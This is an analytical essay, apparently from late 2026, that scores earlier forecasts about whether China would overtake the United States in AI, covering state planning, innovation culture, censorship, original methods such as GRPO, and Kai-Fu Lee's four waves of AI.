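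The essay is also unclear about what China would lead in. At one point Allison and Schmidt warned that China could overtake the United States in *applying* AI. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019) cited survey figures for 2018 in which 32% of Chinese firms were adopting AI, compared with 22% of American firms. By that measure China was already ahead when they wrote, and Allison and Schmidt would deserve no credit for foresight.

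Allison and Schmidt also made two conditional forecasts. China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about applying known methods, and the United States would if it brought breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning. Allison and colleagues repeated both forecasts in 2021 and added hardware breakthroughs to the second condition. The American lead in language models fits the second forecast well, but almost any decade contains both breakthroughs and routine use, so the forecasters could afterwards choose whichever description fit the result.

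As worded in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, the NSCAI's claim is that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass" the United States in the next decade. This describes what China could do and gives no probability, so it gets the same verdict as other "could" warnings. Readers probably took it as a stronger claim. According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, it strengthened a belief, already common among senior policy-makers in both parties, that the United States risked losing. If scored as a firm forecast, it would be "not yet due".

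Chaillan was the most confident of the group. BusinessLIVE's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021) quoted him as saying that the United States had no "competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". He more likely meant that the outcome was certain than that China had already won, because American models were still ahead. The article itself opened by stating that China had won. If "a done deal" means a probability of at least 95%, Chaillan's Brier score will be at least 0.90 if the United States is still competitive at the deadline and at most 0.0025 if it is not.

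Chaillan's reasoning also differed from the others'. He blamed the slow pace of change in the American military, according to The Express Tribune's *China has won AI battle with US, Pentagon's ex-software chief says*. His argument concerned American government at least as much as Chinese planning, and it had little to do with the private companies that built the leading American models.

Four of the claims in the table have been scored right or wrong. Two correctly predicted that the American lead would last, and two wrongly predicted that it would end. The persistence baseline, which simply predicts that the lead will last, was therefore right on all four, and nobody in this group has yet beaten it. Most of the claims that could do so are not due until 2030 or later.

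### How independent the forecasts were

The forecasts had much in common because Schmidt contributed to four of the five sources. He gave the 2017 talk, co-wrote the 2020 essay, chaired the NSCAI and reviewed the 2021 Belfer paper before publication. Fortune noted that he had invested in AI start-ups and owned a large stake in Alphabet.

Allison and colleagues listed Schmidt first among their key sources on AI. They credited him with their main finding, that China was now a "full-spectrum peer competitor", and cited the essay he had written with Allison. They then quoted the NSCAI's forecast and Chaillan's remark in support. A reader could easily have thought that several experts had independently reached the same conclusion. If China does take the lead by 2031, counting one successful forecast, or at most two, would be fairer than counting four.

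### An interim reading

The claims due in 2030 and 2031 could still come true. On Epoch's index, the American lead shrank by 3.4 points in the first eight months of 2026, to 5.2. It would disappear in about another year at that pace, or in about 17 years at the pace of the previous two years.

Neither date is a good forecast, because most of the recent narrowing came from individual releases such as Kimi K3, and a new American model can undo it within days. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a broader assessment from the spring, is consistent with the scores. It put the United States ahead in frontier models and in the use of advanced computing, and credited China with many AI engineers and low-cost models. China was much closer to the United States in 2026 than in 2020, but it had not taken the lead and was far from dominant.

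### Analysts who counted capabilities instead

Some analysts at the time were less impressed by the plan. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2018 that it was only one part of China's approach to AI. Local governments and companies had started working on AI before the plan, and ministries were competing to control the policy. The State Council eventually gave 15 offices a role in carrying out the plan.

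Ding also tested the popular claim that China was winning. He estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI development, then averaged the four shares with equal weights.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
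| Research | AI experts; presentations at a major conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies and investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | | 17% | 33% |

China scored about half as much as the United States. The gap would be smaller if data mattered more than the other three drivers, as Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, believed. Ding replied that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to draw level. If data has weight *w* and each of the others has weight 1, China's total is 48.5 + 20*w* and the American total is 124.6 + 5.5*w*. These are equal when *w* is about 5.2, somewhat higher than Ding's figure, and data would then carry nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

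Ding called the index a first estimate, and its measures are rough. For example, the number of phone users is a poor measure of how useful their data are. The index also described the present, and Ding thought it too early for firm conclusions about the long term. It therefore offers no forecast of leadership to score, though anyone using it to predict the next few years would have expected the United States to stay ahead.

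Castro and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. They assigned points to each of about 30 measures and divided those points among China, the European Union and the United States in proportion to their results, or by rank where good data weren't available. In 2019 the United States scored 44.2 out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. *Who Is Winning the AI Race: 2021 Update* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) revised about half of the measures, with these results.

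| Category | Points available | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company development | 25 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 15.5 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | 32.0 | 23.3 | 44.6 |

The United States would still lead China if all six categories were weighted equally, but by less, at about 43 to 34. Adjusting for the size of the workforce widened the gap, to 58.0 against 17.8, and put China behind the European Union. That adjustment is less useful for judging which country will build the best model, because a company needs enough researchers and money in total, regardless of the country's population.

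The two authors were more pessimistic about the American lead than their scores suggested. The lead had grown slightly, from 11.9 points to 12.6, yet they wrote that without significant policy changes China would "eventually close the gap". They reasoned that China had gained on the United States in more than half of the updated measures, while the United States had done very well in a few with large weights, such as venture capital. The forecast is reasonable, but both it and the 2019 remark that the order "could change in coming years" are too vague to score because they have no deadline. The press release for the 2019 report, ITIF (2019), used stronger language, describing China's initiatives as "poised to challenge U.S. dominance".

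These comparisons also show why Allison and Schmidt saw China as an equal when others working from similar evidence did not. Allison and Schmidt wrote that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. Castro and colleagues used the same count in 2019 but also added up the machines' performance, of which the United States had 38% and China 30%. Allison and Schmidt also wrote that China had filed 2.5 times as many patents as the United States in 2018. Castro and colleagues counted groups of highly cited AI patents and found 28,031 American ones and 691 Chinese, though their count goes back to 1960, which favours the older industry. A government can meet a target for the number of patents or supercomputers without ensuring their quality.

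The investment figures were a bigger problem. Allison and Schmidt cited growing investment in Chinese start-ups as an early result of Xi's directive. They wrote that Chinese firms received half of the venture capital spent on AI in 2018 and American firms 40 percent. Those proportions match the figures Ding gave for 2017. According to Castro and McLaughlin, American AI firms raised about $10.7 billion in 2018 and Chinese firms $5.4 billion. In 2019 the figures were $14.3 billion and $5.6 billion.

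In December 2021, Allison and colleagues repeated the five-to-four figure, citing a February 2018 article about funding in 2017. One of the "current trends" behind the forecast had reversed three years earlier.

### National champions and outsiders

A forecaster can also be right about the result and wrong about its cause. If the plan worked as Allison and Schmidt described, the companies the government favoured should have produced much of China's progress. The table lists the maker of the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's index at several dates and whether that maker was one of the five champions.

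| Date | Best Chinese model | Developer | One of the five champions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2023 | Qwen-14B | Alibaba | Yes |
| End of 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | No |
| End of 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | No |
| Mid-March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | No |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | No |

Firms outside the group of five made the best Chinese model on four of the five dates. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the champions because Epoch had no scores for Baidu or Tencent. It also covers only five dates and leaves out models that came a close second. Outsiders clearly made many of the most capable Chinese models from late 2023 to 2026, but the evidence is too limited to estimate their percentage share of the progress.

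The outsiders had varied origins. Gul writes that DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and that Z.ai was spun off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The food delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter. It would have been very hard to identify these companies in advance from the State Council's plan.

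Gul lists all five champions among the Chinese companies that still maintain their own models, and they may be doing well in the fields for which the government valued them. The 2020 essay praised iFlytek for speech recognition and SenseTime for face recognition. Most of the essay's evidence came from fields like these, along with mobile payments, drones and 5G. It hardly mentioned language models, which later became the main measure of the frontier. The closest example was a reading-comprehension contest in which Chinese teams took three of the top five places. The government had backed companies that were strong in the AI of 2017, before the most important kind of AI changed.

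Defenders of the plan can reply that state support worked indirectly, by improving conditions for every company. Education is their best example. According to ITIF (2024), faculty and alumni of Tsinghua, a public university, founded four of China's leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and the company now called Z.ai. ITIF also judged that state-directed funds were effectively supporting promising firms. An outsider in the table may therefore have benefited from the state even though no ministry had named it a champion.

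The same could be true of electricity and chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes frontier AI as requiring talent, data, energy and computing on a scale that only the United States and China can realistically provide. A comparison of the two countries' strategies in *American Affairs* contrasts China's rapid building of power plants and transmission lines with the legal obstacles to building them in the United States, but warns that this contrast is too simple by itself. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, which would have been surprising in 2018, when Ding doubted that China would ever catch up in AI hardware.

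This reply is probably right that the Chinese state helped, but it gives the forecasts less support. Tsinghua was a leading university long before 2017, so a forecaster could have expected good start-ups from it without any AI plan. Indirect support also gives no reason to expect China to take the lead in 2025 or 2030 in particular. Nor was it the only cause, since some of China's progress depended on American chips and on training with the answers of American models. Separating these causes would require knowing how the same companies would have done without the state's money, power and graduates, and no one has a comparison group for that.

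## Forecasts based on innovation culture and political system

Other forecasters thought China's political system would hold it back. They believed China could copy and improve technology but not invent it, so it would stay behind in any field that still needed new ideas. They gave several explanations for this, which lead to different expectations about what Chinese AI companies would achieve.

### Why some expected China only to copy

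Many later versions go back to "Why China Can't Innovate", a March 2014 article by Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan in Harvard Business Review. Allison and colleagues took the phrase "rule-bound rote learners" from it to describe what many people believed about the Chinese. Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan themselves seem to have given a political explanation. According to Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, which discusses what is almost certainly the same article, they blamed Beijing's control of universities, which left "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people".

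Carly Fiorina, a former head of Hewlett-Packard who was running for president, blamed China's education system for a lack of innovation. Fortune (2015) quoted her as saying that "the Chinese can take a test, but what they can't do is innovate". She was arguing that American schools should not imitate Chinese ones, so she had a reason to stress their weaknesses. ChinaFile's *Chinese Netizens to Fiorina* described a surprising amount of support for her remark inside China. This support shows that the belief was not only a foreign prejudice, though it doesn't make the belief true.

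In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that radical innovation comes from societies that let people pursue controversial ideas, and that China's censored internet and pressure to conform would discourage it. The Brookings commentary describes a milder form of political control. Party members held 30 to 40% of the board seats in Chinese engineering societies, and a Party member could end a rambling discussion by remarking that "The Party would not be interested".

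Frey compared China with Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States in computing. Japan failed even without heavy censorship, so Frey thought China would find it harder. But the comparison weakens the argument, because Japan's failure shows that a challenger can fall short for reasons unrelated to its political system.

A third explanation was that Chinese institutions rewarded safe, incremental work. Li, Tong and Xiao argued in *Is China Emerging as the Global Leader in AI*, in February 2021, that the conditions that had helped China catch up might hinder it at the frontier. CSET quoted their judgment that "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking". Wang Liwei, a professor at Peking University, had a similar worry, probably in 2019. Hu reported in *China risks falling further behind the US in AI* that Wang thought China was too weak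 in basic research and that the next breakthrough was more likely to happen in America.

The remaining explanation was weak legal protection for intellectual property. In *China Can't be A Global Innovation Leader*, Gupta and Wang conceded that this might help China acquire foreign technology, but they thought it gave the country's most talented people little reason to invent, since others could take their work.

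### Why others expected authoritarian rule to help

Some writers thought AI would suit dictatorships. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argued that dictatorships did badly in the 20th century because no central authority could process enough information to make good decisions. He thought machine learning could make centralization "their decisive advantage in the 21st century", because it works better with more data. A government that collected everything about a billion people in one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. Harari's example was medicine, where a state could order all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced.

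In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2019), the investor George Soros said that AI's instruments of control gave authoritarian regimes an "inherent advantage" over open societies. This sounds like a forecast about AI leadership, but he meant that surveillance helps such regimes and threatens open societies. A regime could gain that advantage with AI it had bought or copied, so the claim is not a forecast of which country would build the best systems.

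The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy* goes further, disputing the old Western belief that only free people in open societies can innovate in information technology and describing a "powerful positive feedback loop" between Communist Party rule and progress in AI. Kai-Fu Lee based his forecast less on the state than on China's entrepreneurs, whom he expected to beat American inventors by competing harder.

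### What each explanation implies

Every version of the copying argument implies that the United States would stay ahead, so the US lead is not evidence for one version over another. Choosing between them requires evidence on the points where they differ.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were correct |
|---|---|
| Rote education | Researchers who studied in China invent little, wherever they work; in the extreme version, China has no models near the frontier |
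| Political control | Chinese AI does worse when the Party tightens its grip, and censorship makes language models less capable |
| Safe, incremental work | Chinese companies follow quickly but make no first discoveries |
| Weak protection for ideas | Inventors hide their methods, or leave the country |
| Centralised data | Authoritarian states build better AI wherever personal data matter |
| Hard competition | Chinese companies win even with products that Americans invented |

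### Original methods from Chinese laboratories

The extreme version of the education argument had failed by 2026 at the latest, when Kimi K3 trailed the best American model by only about six months. But a model can come close to the frontier without any new ideas, so a better test is whether Chinese researchers produced methods that foreign rivals adopted.

One such method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. It trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program rewards correct answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. To judge an attempt, the program needs to know how well the model usually does on that problem. The standard method at the time used a second large model to estimate this. With GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times and the program compares each answer with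 the others:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the reward for one answer, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model answers eight times and is right twice, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training favours the right answers without needing a second model.

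The American chip company NVIDIA (2025) used GRPO, with an adjustment, to train its Nemotron 3 models in mathematics, coding and other skills. GRPO modifies an earlier method from OpenAI, but most useful methods, including the transformer, build on earlier work.

Multi-token prediction, another technique that NVIDIA shares with DeepSeek, is a weaker example. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), while this technique trains it to predict several tokens ahead. NVIDIA cited DeepSeek's results as evidence that this improves a model, and measured an average gain of about 2.4% in its own test. But it credited the original formulation to Gloeckle and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta. DeepSeek adopted a Western idea early and showed that it worked in a large model, which is good engineering and roughly what people who saw China as a fast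 follower would expect.

An older example is stronger evidence against the education argument. In December 2015, a few months after Fiorina's remark, four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers so that much deeper networks can be trained. All four had studied in mainland China. Nearly every language model now uses the same kind of shortcut. Because the laboratory belonged to an American company, the case is weaker evidence about Chinese institutions than about Chinese education.

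DeepSeek's staff provide better evidence about the institutions. Hoover Institution (2026) examined who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations had worked only at Chinese institutions, as had 10 of the 31 who contributed to all seven papers. Foreign training may still have mattered a good deal, since the 80 authors who had worked or studied in the United States were the most cited.

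The claim that people educated in China can't invent is therefore wrong. Chinese schools may still produce fewer inventors than they could, but Fiorina didn't claim that, and these examples aren't enough to determine whether it's true.

It is harder to tell how much the leading American companies draw on Chinese research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they train their models, so the known borrowers are mostly companies that publish their methods, such as NVIDIA. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This is also borrowing, but it doesn't show that the methods behind those models were original.

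### Following without going first

The incremental-work argument has held up better. On Epoch's index, no Chinese model had taken the overall lead by September 2026. The main new types of language system also appeared first in the United States: GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, about four months later.

Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, gave a similar account in *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026) ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). Qi wrote that American companies tend to explore new directions and Chinese companies then achieve similar results more cheaply, though he also credited DeepSeek with original work. ByteDance's video generator Seedance fits this pattern, because OpenAI had shown its video model Sora more than a year before the first Seedance model.

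This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two countries had been equally likely to produce each of the three new types of language system, the chance of all three being American would still have been one in eight. The chances were also unequal, because American companies had far more computing power. A forecaster who looked only at chips would also have expected Americans to produce them first.

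If Chinese culture discouraged original ideas, there should be few of them even in areas where ideas take few resources to test. If the main problem was a shortage of chips, Chinese researchers should be inventive about saving compute. The evidence favours the shortage. GRPO removes the need for a second model, and several other Chinese methods reduce the computation needed for attention, which relates each piece of text to all the others in a language model. Without such methods, doubling the length of the text requires about four times as many comparisons.

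*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese labs had found algorithms that cut the complexity of these calculations by "an order of magnitude". He thought they had done so because they had less compute. DeepSeek went further in a paper on the basic architecture of AI models. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026) reported that the company had used the new design to train models of up to 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek's work was original, but it too was partly an attempt to save money.

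Defenders of the copying argument can correctly say that DeepSeek was still following OpenAI, even though it matched OpenAI's model within months. DeepSeek could see from that model that reasoning at length worked, which saved it from spending money on a direction that might have failed. But being second doesn't show that a company can't invent. OpenAI had kept the details of its method secret, so DeepSeek had to develop its own, which it then published.

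It is disputed how much of this DeepSeek did unaided. In September 2026 three American agencies accused it and five other Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". According to Qi, Anthropic had already reported that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures suggest a serious effort to learn from a rival, but nobody has measured how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

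American companies began to restrict this kind of copying more tightly in 2026, so the Chinese lag should grow if the copying was essential. Qi reported in December that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, and the same model had ranked fourth under the old ones, so its fall isn't yet evidence that the restrictions worked.

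The reply that China is following others is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. If China lags, proponents can say the country can't innovate. If it almost catches up, they can say it is following quickly, and if it comes first at something, they can say it improved on someone else's idea. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* describes a version by Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who considers China weak at going from "0 to 1" and strong at going from "1 to 10". This is a reasonable summary of the record so far, but almost any invention can be placed in either group after the fact. Residual networks and GRPO, for example, improved on older methods and also changed how other people trained models.

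A scorer could make the claim checkable by listing in advance what counts as a first, such as a new type of system that at least two foreign companies copy within a year. Under that rule, the forecast that "Chinese companies will follow quickly without going first" is right for the major types of language system up to late 2026, but "China cannot invent" is wrong if the rule also covers training methods.

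### Censorship and changes in political control

Censorship could make a language model give evasive or false answers on political subjects, or it could damage the model's general ability. The first effect is close to certain in China, where rules have required public chatbots to respect "core socialist values" since 2023. But mathematics and coding benchmarks can't detect this effect, so measuring it would require a separate test of political questions.

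There is little sign of the second effect. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model on tournament mathematics but fell far behind on rewriting software. Neither subject is politically sensitive, so censorship is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger in software.

A subtler version of the argument is that political control makes people cautious. Changes in the degree of control allow a partial test of this. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes light regulation and heavy investment from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, and looser rules from then until early 2025. If control discourages invention, China should have done worst during the crackdown and better afterwards.

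That is roughly what happened. China had no equivalent of GPT-3 in 2020 or ChatGPT in 2022, and its companies narrowed the gap after the Party loosened the rules. But ChatGPT also appeared at the end of 2022 and gave every technology company a reason to build language models, so Chinese companies might have recovered anyway. The timing is still evidence against a feedback loop between Party rule and AI, because the fastest progress in language models came after the Party reduced its control.

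Political control may therefore slow AI development, but only one episode supports this. Frey's more specific argument, that AI needed decentralised experimentation and that this put China at a disadvantage, has held up less well. By 2026, Gul wrote, the many Chinese companies building models were competing as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals. An authoritarian government had not prevented them from trying many different approaches.

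### Secrecy and emigration

Several Chinese companies made their methods public, which one would not expect if weak legal protection discouraged inventors. DeepSeek published both its methods and its models, and OODA Loop noted that Chinese AI companies were making a growing share of their research public. The leading American companies became more secretive, even though the United States has stronger legal protection.

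Gupta and Wang could reply that a company loses little by publishing an idea it can't protect anyway. But then both secrecy and openness would fit their argument, so neither would be evidence for it. Weak protection at least didn't stop DeepSeek from investing in new methods.

Data on DeepSeek's researchers show that a strong Chinese company could attract people back, but not what share of Chinese researchers leave. According to the Hoover Institution, 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States returned. But anyone who left China for good was unlikely to be in this group, because it includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Evidence about founders has the same problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, stayed in China, but one successful company isn't evidence about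 people who emigrated and founded companies elsewhere.

### Centralised data and hard competition

Harari's mechanism seems to have worked only in narrow areas such as facial recognition. Frontier language models were trained mostly on text that companies could collect without a central database of citizens, and the best ones were developed in a democracy. Medicine, Harari's example, needs a separate test because a country could lead in medical AI without having the best general model.

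The argument from competition was half right. Chinese companies became very good at making cheaper alternatives to American models, but they did not overtake American companies in general capability. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that in the business tasks his company tracked, Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering work "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. American models were still better at the hardest tasks. Qi noted that some OpenAI and Google models had begun to compete on cost, so the Chinese price advantage may not last.

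### Verdicts on the dated forecasts

Most of these writers were explaining how innovation works, and few of them gave a deadline.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fiorina, 2015 | The Chinese can't innovate | Wrong |
| Harari, October 2018 | Centralised data "may" give dictatorships a decisive advantage | Too vague to score |
| Soros, January 2019 | AI gives authoritarian regimes an "inherent advantage" | Too vague to score |
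| Wang, probably 2019 | The next breakthrough is more likely in America than in China | Right |
| Frey, June 2020 | China is unlikely to overtake the United States in AI | Too vague to score |
| Li and colleagues, February 2021 | The conditions behind China's rise might hinder it at the frontier | Too vague to score |

Fiorina's claim can be scored without a deadline because it is a flat denial, which a single clear counterexample would disprove. Wang's claim can also be scored without one because the next breakthrough settles it, and GPT-3 is the obvious candidate for that breakthrough. The persistence baseline would have given the same answer as Wang.

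Frey's forecast is harder to fault because it has been right so far. With a deadline of the end of 2025, it would count as a success, though again no better than assuming that the current leader would stay ahead. His reasons would score lower, because he thought that deep learning's need for data was an impasse and that whoever got past it first would lead. OpenAI had published GPT-3 three weeks before his forecast, and American companies then stayed ahead partly by training much larger models on much more text.

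## Forecasts based on data and speed of deployment

Frey saw deep learning's need for data as an obstacle, but Kai-Fu Lee thought it favoured China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he argued that the important discoveries had already happened, so the country with the most data, China, would win. The book reached sixth place on the New York Times bestseller list, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business.

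### From discovery to data

Lee's argument starts with the claim that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) wrote that the field had seen "only one true breakthrough in 60 years", deep learning. He argued that human-level AI would need dozens more breakthroughs and that there was no known way to engineer it. In the meantime, he expected companies to compete to apply deep learning to more and more tasks, much as earlier companies had found uses for electricity.

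*Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (Barrett, 2018) quoted Lee as saying that the race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better". Lee thought Chinese entrepreneurs had an advantage because they worked harder and copied without embarrassment. He told a conference in San Francisco that they worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six or seven days a week.

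Lee also thought brilliant researchers would matter less. He wrote that talent brings diminishing returns above a certain threshold, and that an average engineer with far more data can outperform the world's leading experts. This argument discounted the main American advantage, since Lee accepted that the United States still had the best researchers.

The last step in Lee's argument was that China had the most data. In the book's best-known image, data is the new oil and "China is the new Saudi Arabia". The comparison rested on the number of internet users in China, which Pressman and Chandler (2018) put at more than 800 million in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. Lee's stronger argument was about the quality of the data. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he conceded that Google probably had more users than Tencent, the company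 behind the messaging app WeChat, but he thought Tencent's data were better because its users shared a language and a culture, and because WeChat recorded so much about each of them. The average Chinese internet user spent half of their online time in the app, which also handled payments, taxis and food orders.

Lee acknowledged in the book that his whole argument depends on the first step. He wrote that if another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning came soon, inside a secretive company, it could bring back an age of discovery in which elite researchers gave the United States the advantage. A new method might also need different data or less of it. Anyone scoring his forecast of Chinese leadership therefore has to decide whether such a breakthrough happened.

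Lee's investments also matched his forecasts. His fund, Sinovation Ventures, had backed Megvii, which makes facial-recognition software, and WeRide, which makes driverless cars. He expected China to gain on the United States or extend its lead in both fields.

### The four waves

Lee divided AI into four "waves" and estimated how capability in each was split between the two countries at the time and how it would be split five years later. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases to recommend products, articles and videos. Business AI uses companies' existing records, for example to decide who gets a loan. Perception AI recognises faces, speech and objects, and autonomous AI controls cars, drones and robots. The figures below come from *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021), an investor's summary of Lee's book.

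| Wave | China–US balance in 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Level | 60–40 |
| Business | United States far ahead | 30–70 |
| Perception | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous | 10–90 | 50–50 |

With equal weights, the forecasts for 2023 average 55–45 in China's favour. Without perception AI, the wave that includes facial recognition, they average 47–53, so China's overall forecast lead depended on that wave.

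Lee's exact ratios can't be scored because he didn't say what they were shares of. A scorer can still check which country led in each wave, or whether the two were level.

No available measure is well suited to internet AI. Chinese censors block many American services, so neither country's home market is a fair test. The best evidence for Lee is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which competes directly with American apps abroad and became the most downloaded app in the world. The best evidence against him is his own remark at a 2025 conference, reported by VentureBeat, that Chinese companies were "likely" to match or surpass American ones in consumer uses of AI. In 2018 he had estimated that they would already be slightly ahead by 2023, although the later remark covers more than recommendations.

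The closest measure for business AI is the share of firms using it. In survey figures for 2018, 32% of Chinese firms used AI, compared with 22% of American firms, which contradicts both Lee's starting point and his forecast. Financial measures favour the United States. The Wire China cited an estimate in early 2025 that China's AI sector was a quarter of the size of America's, a China–US split of 20–80. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported private AI investment in 2025 of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, or about 4–96. Both financial measures cover all of AI, so they are only rough guides to how well banks and hospitals use their records.

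Lee was probably right that China would lead in perception AI. In BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, he said that four Chinese computer-vision companies already led the world in deploying it. China's contest wins and its cities' camera networks support his forecast of a Chinese lead, but nothing supports his predicted split of 80–20 in China's favor over, say, 65–35.

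Autonomous AI is the hardest wave to score. Lee could hardly have been counting industrial robots, the obvious measure, when he put the United States ahead by 90–10 in 2018. Growth rates in the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) imply that Chinese electronics and car factories alone installed about 70,000 robots in 2019, almost twice as many as the whole United States installed in 2025. Lee was more likely thinking of driverless cars, but driverless services were still too small in 2023 to compare usefully. The United States probably had the better technology in 2026. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that people in the industry widely saw Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders.

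| Wave | Measure used | Verdict for September 2023 | Verdict for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | None fits | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Business | Firms using AI; size of the AI industry; private investment | Partly right | Partly right |
| Perception | Use of face and speech recognition | Right about the leader | Right about the leader |
| Autonomous | Driverless technology | Too vague to score | Probably wrong |

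A persistence forecast, which assumes that current standings will hold, would have kept the United States ahead in business and autonomous AI and China ahead in perception AI. Lee's forecast differed in expecting China to move ahead in internet AI and draw level in autonomous AI. Neither prediction has clearly come true, so his forecasts for the four waves of AI give no evidence that he could beat the persistence forecast.

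### When China would take the lead

Lee also made a simpler forecast about AI as a whole. In September 2018, he said that the United States was ahead but China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig*. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so a recording of the talk would be better evidence of his wording.

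The forecast was wrong when judged by which country had the most capable public model. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at least nine points ahead of every Chinese model on Epoch's index throughout September 2023. China may not have been second, because Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi, outscored every Chinese model on the index for most of that month.

Lee's forecast must have been at least partly about something other than the use of AI. In 2018 he said the United States led, but by the survey figures for firms, China was already ahead in using AI that year. Still, a forecast about using AI rather than building the best model would fit the rest of his argument, and China did lead in some uses in 2023.

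The exception in Lee's book is a better defence, because large language models could count as a breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. But much of that breakthrough was made public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper, although it kept most details of GPT-4 secret. The Register also mentioned no exception when it reported the five-year forecast. "Wrong" is therefore the better verdict, but a scorer who thought the exception applied would exclude the forecast.

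Other reports gave different deadlines for Lee's forecast. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported him as saying that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. Pressman and Chandler wrote that the book predicted China would overtake "within a decade". The verdicts below treat these versions separately, because Lee's defenders or critics could otherwise choose whichever date suited them.

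| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China could pass the United States in two years | About 2020 | Too vague to score |
| China takes the lead in five years | September 2023 | Wrong |
| China overtakes the United States within a decade | September 2028 | Not yet due |
| The two countries leave all others far behind | None given | Partly right |

The last claim comes from the book, where Lee wrote that any gap between China and the United States would "pale in comparison" with the gap between those two and everyone else. By 2020 he thought this had happened, saying in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI* that there was "now a clear US-China AI duopoly".

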